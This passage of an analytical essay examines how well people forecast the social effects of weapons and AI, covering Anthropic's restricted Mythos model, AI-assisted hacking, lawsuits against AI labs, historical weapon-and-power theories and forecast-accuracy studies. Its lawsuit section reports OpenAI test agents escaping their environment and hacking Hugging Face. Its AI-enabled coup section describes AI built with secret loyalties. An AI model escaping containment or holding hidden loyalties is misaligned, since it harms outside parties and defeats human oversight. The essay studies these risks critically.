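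Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while the case continued.

A developer's refusal can limit what an army does with that developer's model, but it is much weaker evidence about what the army will do with AI in general, because the army can buy from someone else.

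### A restricted model and a rise in hacking

A developer can also limit who gets a new model through a staged release, giving it to a few users first and widening access as the developer learns more about the risks. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions over nine months and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was reasonable but early, since much better models later made such text very cheap to produce.

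In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic was implicitly predicting that general access would make cyberattacks considerably worse.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the AI model Mythos. It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

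If Epoch AI was right, models on the ordinary trend would have caught up with Mythos by about November, so restricting it could give defenders only months to prepare. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public before then, on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The centre found that attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all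 of those the centre had seen.

Anyone who predicted in April that AI would lead to more hacking by the end of the year was right, but a prediction that attackers would soon use unfamiliar methods was wrong, at least about the attacks the centre described. The low price of ordinary models seems to have mattered more than the capability of the best one.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic's restriction helped. The organisations in Project Glasswing may have fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, much as shelters reduced casualties in British cities, but nobody can count any attacks this prevented. The rise in attacks does not prove that the restriction failed, because attackers could use other models.

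### What a capability test leaves out

Developers and governments often base such decisions on capability tests, which measure what an AI model can do or can help a person do. Trusilo and Danks recommend giving a model to panels of non-experts and comparing their performance with that of experts. For example, testers might compare college students with experienced commanders to see whether AI helps untrained people plan a military operation.

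*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a more rigorous test. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the AI group (four people) completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (five people). The difference was too small to be statistically significant.

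The result is only partly reassuring, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, although those differences were not significant either. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones may help more.

Even a perfect version of this trial would show only what novices can do, not how many people want to make a biological weapon, whether suppliers or the police would stop them, or how the public would react to an attack. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation likewise paid too little attention to who wanted the weapon.

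The social consequences might not depend on whether AI has the feared capability. If a government believed that AI would let anyone make a dangerous virus, it might license every laboratory and monitor what people asked their chatbots. These measures would change people's lives even if the belief were wrong, just as Britain reorganised its hospitals for air raid casualties, most of whom never arrived. A forecaster would have to predict what the government would believe as well as what the AI could do.

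### Forecasts as evidence in court

Foreseeability has also become a legal question. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". The complaint notes that OpenAI had itself warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years. It also alleges that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

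California accuses OpenAI of breaking its unfair competition law and of being a public nuisance, meaning something that harms the public's health, safety or comfort. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

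OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

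If every lab has the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But if every lab had already identified the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which is a claim about what the company foresaw. Bonta's statement that the attack was foreseeable is a claim about what a careful company would have expected. The second claim is easier to prove because it does not require evidence of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking.

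It is also more vulnerable to hindsight bias. A judge or jury will know the attack happened, so the signs in the weeks before it may look clearer than they did at the time. Dated messages from inside the company would help, as would knowing how many of the 80 incidents harmed anyone outside OpenAI. If several did, another attack was easy to foresee, but if none did, the company has a better excuse.

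Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a much broader case. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Like California, they are suing under the state's unfair competition law.

The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings as evidence. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In 2023 Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

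Amodei's estimate is almost impossible to score as a forecast, because it is a single probability with no date and "badly" could mean many things. The nonprofits can still use it without showing that it is correct, because it suggests that he took the danger seriously and went on building the technology. Anthropic has long answered such criticism by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. Rotblat eventually rejected a similar argument about the atomic bomb.

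The nonprofits' case is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) says the companies' systems "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". There is good evidence that AI has contributed to cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices, although it did not test the newest models or people with more training.

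Using warnings as evidence may discourage people from giving them. If courts treat an executive's public forecast as an admission, company lawyers will advise executives to stop making forecasts. Trusilo and Danks would still hold the companies responsible for foreseeable harm, but outsiders would find it harder to learn what the companies had expected.

Some of these lawsuits may change the outcomes they concern. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge has not yet ruled, and the company may have had other reasons for the pause, including the attack in July.

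## Whether a weapon's cost predicts who holds power

With a reliable rule linking kinds of weapons to kinds of societies, forecasters would not have to start afresh with every invention. The oldest proposed rule is that power goes to the people who can afford to fight. If so, a new weapon's price gives a first idea of who will rule once armies adopt it.

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed in *Politics* that only rich men could keep horses. Greek cities that relied on cavalry, such as Eretria and Chalcis, had therefore been oligarchies, in which a few wealthy men ruled. He added that heavy infantry also favoured oligarchy, because the service suited the rich better than the poor, but he called light troops and navies "wholly democratic".

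The English writer George Orwell made the rule more general in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. He argued that despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He acknowledged that the rule had exceptions.

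In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski focused on the share of a population that takes part in war, which he called the military participation ratio. He expected a high ratio to reduce inequality and a low one to increase it. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*, he thought that all power ultimately depends on the ability to compel people by violence, so those who hold military power almost always form the top layer of society. He also allowed for other influences, including who equips and pays the soldiers and how easily a government can put down a revolt.

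### How the rule is supposed to work

A weapon's price and how hard it is to use determine who can own and use it. Rulers who need those people to fight for them have to keep them willing, so the fighters can demand something in return, such as land, lower taxes or a vote. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces this last idea to a fifth-century BC Athenian text by an unknown writer known as Pseudo-Xenophon.

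A weapon's price and the number of people it needs can lead to opposite predictions about who holds power. Orwell considered the battleship tyrannical because it is expensive, while Aristotle considered navies democratic because poor men served in them. A trireme, the standard Greek warship, was expensive to build and run, but it also needed about 170 rowers, so a fleet of a hundred needed about 17,000.

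| | Needs many people | Needs few people |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Pikes, rifles | Small drones that choose their own targets |
| **Expensive** | Triremes, armies supplied by rail | Knights, nuclear missiles |

Orwell and Andreski would both predict that rifles help ordinary people and that nuclear missiles help a small elite. They would disagree about triremes and cheap autonomous drones.

Even people whom a ruler needs may get nothing for their service. The sociologist Yagil Levy uses "convertibility" to mean a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into civilian rewards, above all rights. The participation ratio is only one of five variables he thinks affect it. Conscripts who can vote, strike or join a veterans' association have ways to press a claim that conscripted serfs lack.

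Rulers can also foresee the danger. Aristotle noted that lightly armed poor men often beat cavalry and heavy infantry in civil conflicts, so an oligarchy that recruits such troops from the lower classes "raises a power against itself". He advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light troops and to give some of the people a share in government. A city that took this advice might stay an oligarchy even if light troops won all its wars, in which case Aristotle's forecast would have helped prevent the outcome he predicted.

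### Trying the rule on six weapons

Knights in western Europe fit the rule well, because their equipment was very expensive and mounted landowners dominated politics. The rule fits less well elsewhere. The Byzantine Empire, for example, had armoured cavalry but no feudal lords.

A ruler with enough money can pay men to use a cheap weapon without giving them any say in government. Pikes were about as cheap as a weapon can be, and the Swiss who made them famous largely governed themselves, but pikemen also fought for kings. Philip II of Macedon armed his infantry with long pikes and defeated Athens and Thebes in 338 BC. In the sixteenth century, the kings of France hired Swiss pikemen.

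In Aristotle's account of early Greece, political power depended on more than equipment. Horsemen ruled after the kings because heavy infantry was useless without discipline and nobody yet understood tactics. Once cities had grown and come to depend on infantry, he wrote, more people shared in government. A forecaster who knew only the price of a spear and shield would have missed this change, because it came from drill and larger populations.

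Siege guns better support the rule that costly weapons lead to despotism, since they strengthened the kings who could afford them. But the Dutch Republic had equally modern armies and no absolute king, so the rule has exceptions.

Orwell thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible, because workshops almost anywhere could produce it. But absolute monarchs had already been equipping their armies with muskets for generations. According to Onorato and colleagues, recruiters in this period looked mainly for men poor enough to accept very low pay, and the armies kept them in line with extremely severe punishments. Rulers also hired abroad. In several key battles towards the end of the Thirty Years' War, over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreigners. Rulers needed these armed men, but the men were in no position to ask for a parliament. Even the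 American revolutionaries won at Yorktown in 1781 with the help of a French fleet, whose warships Orwell would have called tyrannical weapons.

Andreski's best evidence comes from the mass armies of the twentieth century. Several countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. Studies that Onorato and colleagues cite link the century's mass wars to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the richest people's share of income, though the wars also destroyed a lot of wealth. But Stalin and Hitler called up millions of men without letting them vote in free elections. The peasants who fought for the Chinese Communists in the 1940s got land reform but not competitive elections.

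Andreski can reasonably be read as writing about inequality, and a dictatorship can be fairly equal, so a dictator with a mass army need not contradict him. But if votes, land, pensions and equal subjection to a dictator all count as rewards for service, it is hard to imagine a mass army that would prove him wrong.

### Orwell's forecast for the atomic bomb

Orwell published predictions based on applying his rule to the atomic bomb, so they can be checked. He expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. Two or three "monstrous super-states" would then divide the world between them and tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other. He thought this would probably end large wars but prolong "a peace that is no peace", and he described a state in permanent "cold war" with its neighbours.

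Orwell forecast relations between the great powers better than the Franck committee had four months earlier, when it thought an arms race was likely to lead to war. But this part of his forecast depended more on his guess about how two nuclear powers would treat each other than on the price of the bomb.

Orwell predicted much less accurately who would hold power inside and beneath the super-states, which was the subject of his rule. He feared that the bomb would rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". Instead, most of Europe's colonies became independent over the next thirty years. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, during a war against Algerian rebels, and left Algeria two years later. At least five of today's nine nuclear powers choose their governments in competitive elections. Orwell also saw no way to upset the balance except through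 slow changes in population. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not consider what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed, as the Soviet Union did in 1991 with thousands of nuclear weapons.

Orwell's rule can be made to fit every war if the dominant weapon is named only after the winner is known. A defender of Orwell could say, for example, that the dominant weapon in Algeria was the rifle, not the bomb, and that may be true. Orwell's other qualifications also make the rule easier to fit to any outcome. A simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and people who "have a chance" may still lose. To forecast fairly from the rule, someone would have to name the dominant weapon in advance and say what counts as expensive.

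### Ten thousand years of weapons and states

Picking six weapons by hand can also introduce bias, so larger samples are worth examining. The scientist Peter Turchin and colleagues use Seshat, a databank that turns historical and archaeological records into variables researchers can count. Their two studies cover 373 societies in 35 regions from the Stone Age to the nineteenth century.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, examined what makes military technology improve. They recorded whether each society used each of 46 military technologies, such as crossbows or chain mail, and tested which conditions in one century predicted better technology in the next. World population, closeness to the Silk Road and the spread of iron and cavalry predicted improvement. A society's own size and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. This matters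 because large states and better weapons might appear together only because large states were better at making weapons, not because weapons helped create large states.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, then looked for the causes of large states. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including trade, irrigation, class conflict and religion. The outcomes were a society's scale, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was. The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three. Farming also helped, but most of the other factors had no consistent effect. Their equation for scale is:

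Scale in the next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Agri + 0.00002 × AgriLag + 0.16 × IronCav, plus a random error.

Agri is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and AgriLag is the number of years since farming began. IronCav is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one with both. One unit of scale means roughly ten times as many people and ten times as much land. Getting both iron and cavalry therefore adds 0.32 units within a century, which makes a society about twice as large as it would otherwise be (10 to the power of 0.32 is about 2.1), and the effect then builds up. In each major region of Eurasia, giant empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

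This is good evidence that military technology and the size of states are connected, but it does not test Aristotle's or Orwell's claims, because the outcomes do not include who rules. A republic and a despotism with the same territory, ranks and officials would get the same scores. The main predictor also combines iron, which became cheap and plentiful, with warhorses, which were expensive. Turchin and colleagues combined them because they spread together and are hard to separate statistically, but Orwell would have expected them to have opposite effects.

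The coding is also open to objection. A yes-or-no entry for crossbows does not show how many people had one, and a century is a long time step when siege guns changed French politics in about thirty years. Gaps in the record can also undermine a result. In 2021 a team that included Turchin and Whitehouse retracted a *Nature* paper on religion, also based on Seshat, after critics showed that its result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. The weapons studies handle gaps more carefully, by filling in several plausible values for missing predictors and comparing the results. Other studies provide little independent check. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat.

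Turchin and colleagues point out that stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have produced it. This is convincing about its invention but less so about its adoption, because empires such as China went to great lengths to get horses, and a state that could do so may already have been growing. Mounted warfare also spread from a single origin, so the Eurasian regions are not fully independent cases, though the statistical analysis adjusts for shared languages and tests for the influence of neighbours. The 2022 study treats its index of weapons as a measure of how intense warfare was. States may have grown because their neighbours threatened them, whatever the weapons cost. The 2021 study warns that its method cannot prove causation.

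### Railways and the mass army

Andreski's version of the rule raises the question of what determines how many people fight. Onorato and colleagues collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and published the final version of their study in 2014. Their working paper gives these averages for years when the countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
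|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew for three centuries, mostly because populations did. The share of people who fought hardly changed until the twentieth century, and muskets, cannon and the first machine guns had little effect on it.

Onorato and colleagues tested whether mobilisation changed after three dates, using 443 country-years of war and comparing each country with itself over time. Mobilisation did not change significantly after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. Before railways, an army of millions would have eaten all the food within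 reach and starved. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, both army size and the share under arms fell.

Because 1859 also fell in the middle of Europe's industrialisation, the date could stand for many things, so Onorato and colleagues added the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles to their analysis. Longer railways were associated with higher mobilisation and cruise missiles with lower, and the dates no longer mattered much. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting a war usually took control of existing lines instead of building more, which makes it less likely that railways grew because governments wanted large armies. They admit that they have no such assurance for cruise missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. Some of the data are also rough. They interpolated missing population figures for the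 Habsburg monarchy and warn that their figures for the Chinese army may be too high.

If they are right, railways, a civilian technology, did more than any weapon to determine how many people fought. Someone in 1830 trying to forecast the participation ratio would have learned more from studying railways than from the price of a rifle.

The study does not test whether large armies led to more rights, and politics can also determine the size of an army. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared the number of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people in Marxist and other countries and found that Marxist states kept unusually large armies. It concluded that regimes shape their armed forces. The Marxist states did not become democracies as a result of their large armies, which counts against the view that military participation brings political rights.

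### Replacing soldiers with machines

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which is an important check on rulers. If AI could do all this work, that check would disappear, and a small group could seize or keep power without their cooperation.

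They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Soldiers' refusals have sometimes mattered a great deal, as in August 1991, when a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. But a refusal doesn't always stop a government from using force. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the Chinese government removed him and sent in others.

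Rulers who could hire foreigners or rely on a small warrior class often had less reason to consider everyone else, and nothing in the history of weapons suggests that a ruler who needed nobody would be more generous. However, this history does not support a forecast that people lose their rights whenever armies shrink. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France followed around the end of the century, and both still hold free elections.

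Those armies still consisted of people, however, and professional soldiers can refuse orders just as conscripts can. In the figures that Onorato and colleagues collected, no great power at war mobilised less than about 0.2 percent of its population, which in the United States today would be nearly 700,000 people. The rule has not been tested on anything close to an army with almost nobody in it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument also covers officials and workers, whom the participation ratio leaves out, so it depends mainly on whether AI can replace all these people. The drones in Ukraine do not settle that question, since most still have human pilots.

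The low price of drones also doesn't determine who would gain from them. Orwell might have called a cheap autonomous drone a democratic weapon because rebels could afford it, while Andreski would have noticed that a government could buy a million of them and do without infantry. Who gains would depend partly on who controls the software and the factories, and on whether the other side can jam the drones or shoot them down.

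It would also depend on how quickly the best AI spreads. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will soon reach other companies and eventually open models. That would make it harder for one group to keep them to itself, but the post also warns that a smaller group could then cause serious political disruption. Causing disruption is easier than governing, though. A dozen hackers might shut down a capital's electricity, but to rule the city afterwards they would need police and officials who obeyed them, or machines that could do those jobs.

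## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A weapon's price doesn't reliably predict its social effects, but people make forecasts without any such rule, and some come true. Famous successes such as Bloch's and Engels's don't show how often forecasts come true, so researchers have collected many old forecasts and scored them all. Their accuracy figures for long-range technical forecasts range from 14 to 76 percent, partly because they disagree about what counts as correct.

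### Eighty-one forecasts about 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare from a magazine article, a think tank's report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. One statement was that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to see several hundred yards ahead.

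Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each grading only those in their own field. A statement scored 1 if, in any technologically developed country, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. No army had to own the system in large numbers or have used it in combat. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because a new weapon's use in combat depends on politics, which they thought people should forecast separately.

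The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information, such as sensors and networks, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lowest average, 0.50, was for weapons that fire at targets in plain view, even though Kott reports in an essay for War on the Rocks that the performance of such weapons has grown regularly for 700 years. A trend in performance does not show which device will continue it, and several of the forecasts were about particular devices, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns. The forecasters also contradicted one another. Peters predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and O'Hanlon predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so the pair could average no more than half marks. They disagreed about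 lasers too, and these two disputes account for four of the nine statements in the group.

The overall figure of 0.76 calls for some caution because some of the forecasts were easy. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" was a fairly safe forecast in 1999, and armies were already using drones as scouts when Peters predicted it in 1991. Kott and Perconti did not compare the forecasters with less informed people, so we don't know how many of the 81 statements an ordinary newspaper reader would have got right. However, they published their scores in 2018, so they may have counted a device that arrived in 2019 or 2020 as a miss.

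Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted. Suppose forecasters name 80 devices and 60 of them appear, along with 60 that nobody mentioned. The forecasters are 75 percent accurate, yet they foresaw only half of the devices that appeared. Kott and Perconti consider this gap serious because an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not expect.

The score covers only technical forecasts. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, strategic questions, and how armies would fight in 2020. They thought many of the forecasts about fighting were exceptionally prescient, but did not score them. In a paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they again put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

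### Why other studies find lower accuracy

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers forecasts of civilian and military technology. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those looking eleven years or more ahead.

Their rule was stricter about timing. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, if someone said in 2000 that a portable engine-stopper would exist in 2020, the margin would be six years, so the device would have to arrive between 2014 and 2026.

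| When the engine-stopper arrives | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Miss | Hit |
| 2017 | Hit | Hit |
| 2024 | Hit | Miss |
| Never | Miss | Miss |

Each rule suits a different purpose. A device's early arrival may not matter to an army choosing which research to fund, but it matters a great deal if the army expects its enemy to have the device in 2020 and it appears in 2008.

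The rule also matters because it mostly tested the kind of prediction that experts seem to be better at. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti's forecasters had to be right about whether a device would exist by 2020, but they were not marked down if it appeared ten years early.

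Timing can't explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different forecasts. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their 14 percent figure is weak evidence about the longest forecasts in Kott and Perconti's sample. But their evidence that accuracy falls as the forecast period gets longer is fairly strong. Long forecasts failed more often even though they had a wider margin, which was six years each way for a twenty-year forecast and less than four months each way for a one-year forecast.

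The longest-range forecasts in these studies come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the grades ran from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and that a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

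Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while those in every other field, including defence, were mostly less than 50 percent correct. The forecasts the experts rated best included the spread of computers in business, and the four worst included human hibernation and a cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because people could already see in 1967 that computers were steadily becoming more powerful and cheaper. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others in the study by Fye and colleagues, so three studies with different rules have found that information technology is easier to forecast.

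Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to call each innovation on their list very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree about 90 to 95 percent of the time. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share of the innovations to come true, which is twice the share that did.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

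Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that he had learned little from past forecasting exercises because so few were suitable for scoring.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but we can't tell whether it was right without deciding how often a reliable forecast may be wrong. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easier to check. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was close but a little high. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000, but the count depends on where each city's boundary is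 drawn, and the available sources did not give a count for 2000 itself.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time has done well if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but badly if they gave each one 90 percent. The difficulty of the questions matters equally, since anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Muehlhauser wanted to compare forecasters with a simple poll or an extended trend line from the same period, but usually neither existed. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts in their study with random guesses, but Open Philanthropy's review found the comparison unconvincing.

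The forecasts that researchers can score may not be typical. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger version of Fye and colleagues' project. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Nobody knows whether the other 1,224 were more or less accurate.

Who does the scoring also matters. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports that forecasts by the blogger and fellow futurists were about 67 percent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent. Albright's outside panel scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts much lower. The futurists had an obvious reason to score themselves generously, but this difference doesn't prove that they did, because the forecasts being scored were not the same.

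### Forecasting who would get the bomb

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by writing precise questions in advance and asking for probabilities. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

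They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

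Suppose that four countries might build a bomb and only Freedonia does. Anna gave Freedonia a 90 percent chance and the others 40 percent each. Boris gave all four 25 percent. Anna's average squared error is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 4, or about 0.12, and Boris's is about 0.19. Anna's probabilities add up to 2.1 new nuclear powers and Boris's add up to one, the correct number. Anna still has the better score, which is the lower one, because she gave Freedonia a much higher chance than the other three.

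*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the nuclear proliferation specialists' average 25-year forecasts for each country, combining the two years of questions.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Became a declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
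| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Average of 18 others | 4% | 8% | No |
| **Number expected in total** | **3.8** | **4.0** | **3** |

Both groups ranked the right three countries highest, but the generalists rated Iraq and Iran almost as high, while the specialists rated them clearly lower. Over all three time spans, the specialists' average score was 0.03 (lower is better), compared with 0.06 for the generalists and 0.08 for a forecast that nothing would ever change. The specialists stayed ahead for the whole 25 years.

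Both groups expected too many new nuclear powers, though they were far closer than President Kennedy was in 1963. The totals in the table are rough because the list of countries changed slightly between 1988 and 1997. By Tetlock and colleagues' measure, the generalists' 25-year probabilities were 6 percentage points too high on average and the specialists' were about 4 points too high. The specialists' error is near the limit of what chance could explain. Neither group overestimated the spread over ten years.

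Much of the specialists' overestimate came from their forecast for Iran. That forecast may have been partly self-defeating, since other governments also saw the danger and put heavy pressure on Iran to stop. An intelligence analyst quoted by MITRE, an American research organisation, argues that nobody can properly measure the accuracy of forecasts because the record rarely shows whether a forecast influenced anyone's decisions.

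Border specialists were no more accurate than the generalists, with an average score of 0.10 compared with 0.09. Both groups did better than a forecast of no change, but they expected too few border changes. Nine happened, including Sudan's division and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

The likely reason is that countries get the bomb in similar ways, while borders change in many different ways. A government needs the means to build a bomb, a strong reason to want one and a willingness to put up with foreign pressure. One participant explained in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them". Forecasting a secession, however, may require knowing one province's politics, and few people know those of Quebec, Kurdistan and southern Sudan equally well.

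The study had only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. It also included many countries that were never likely to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". But the specialists still did better when the researchers counted only the three countries that did get the bomb, or added Iran and a few other doubtful cases.

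The result also depends on the absence of a nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists estimated a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists estimated 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better on that question. If somebody had, the generalists would have scored better, although neither group's reasons for its forecast would have been any different.

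### Comparing the six weapons

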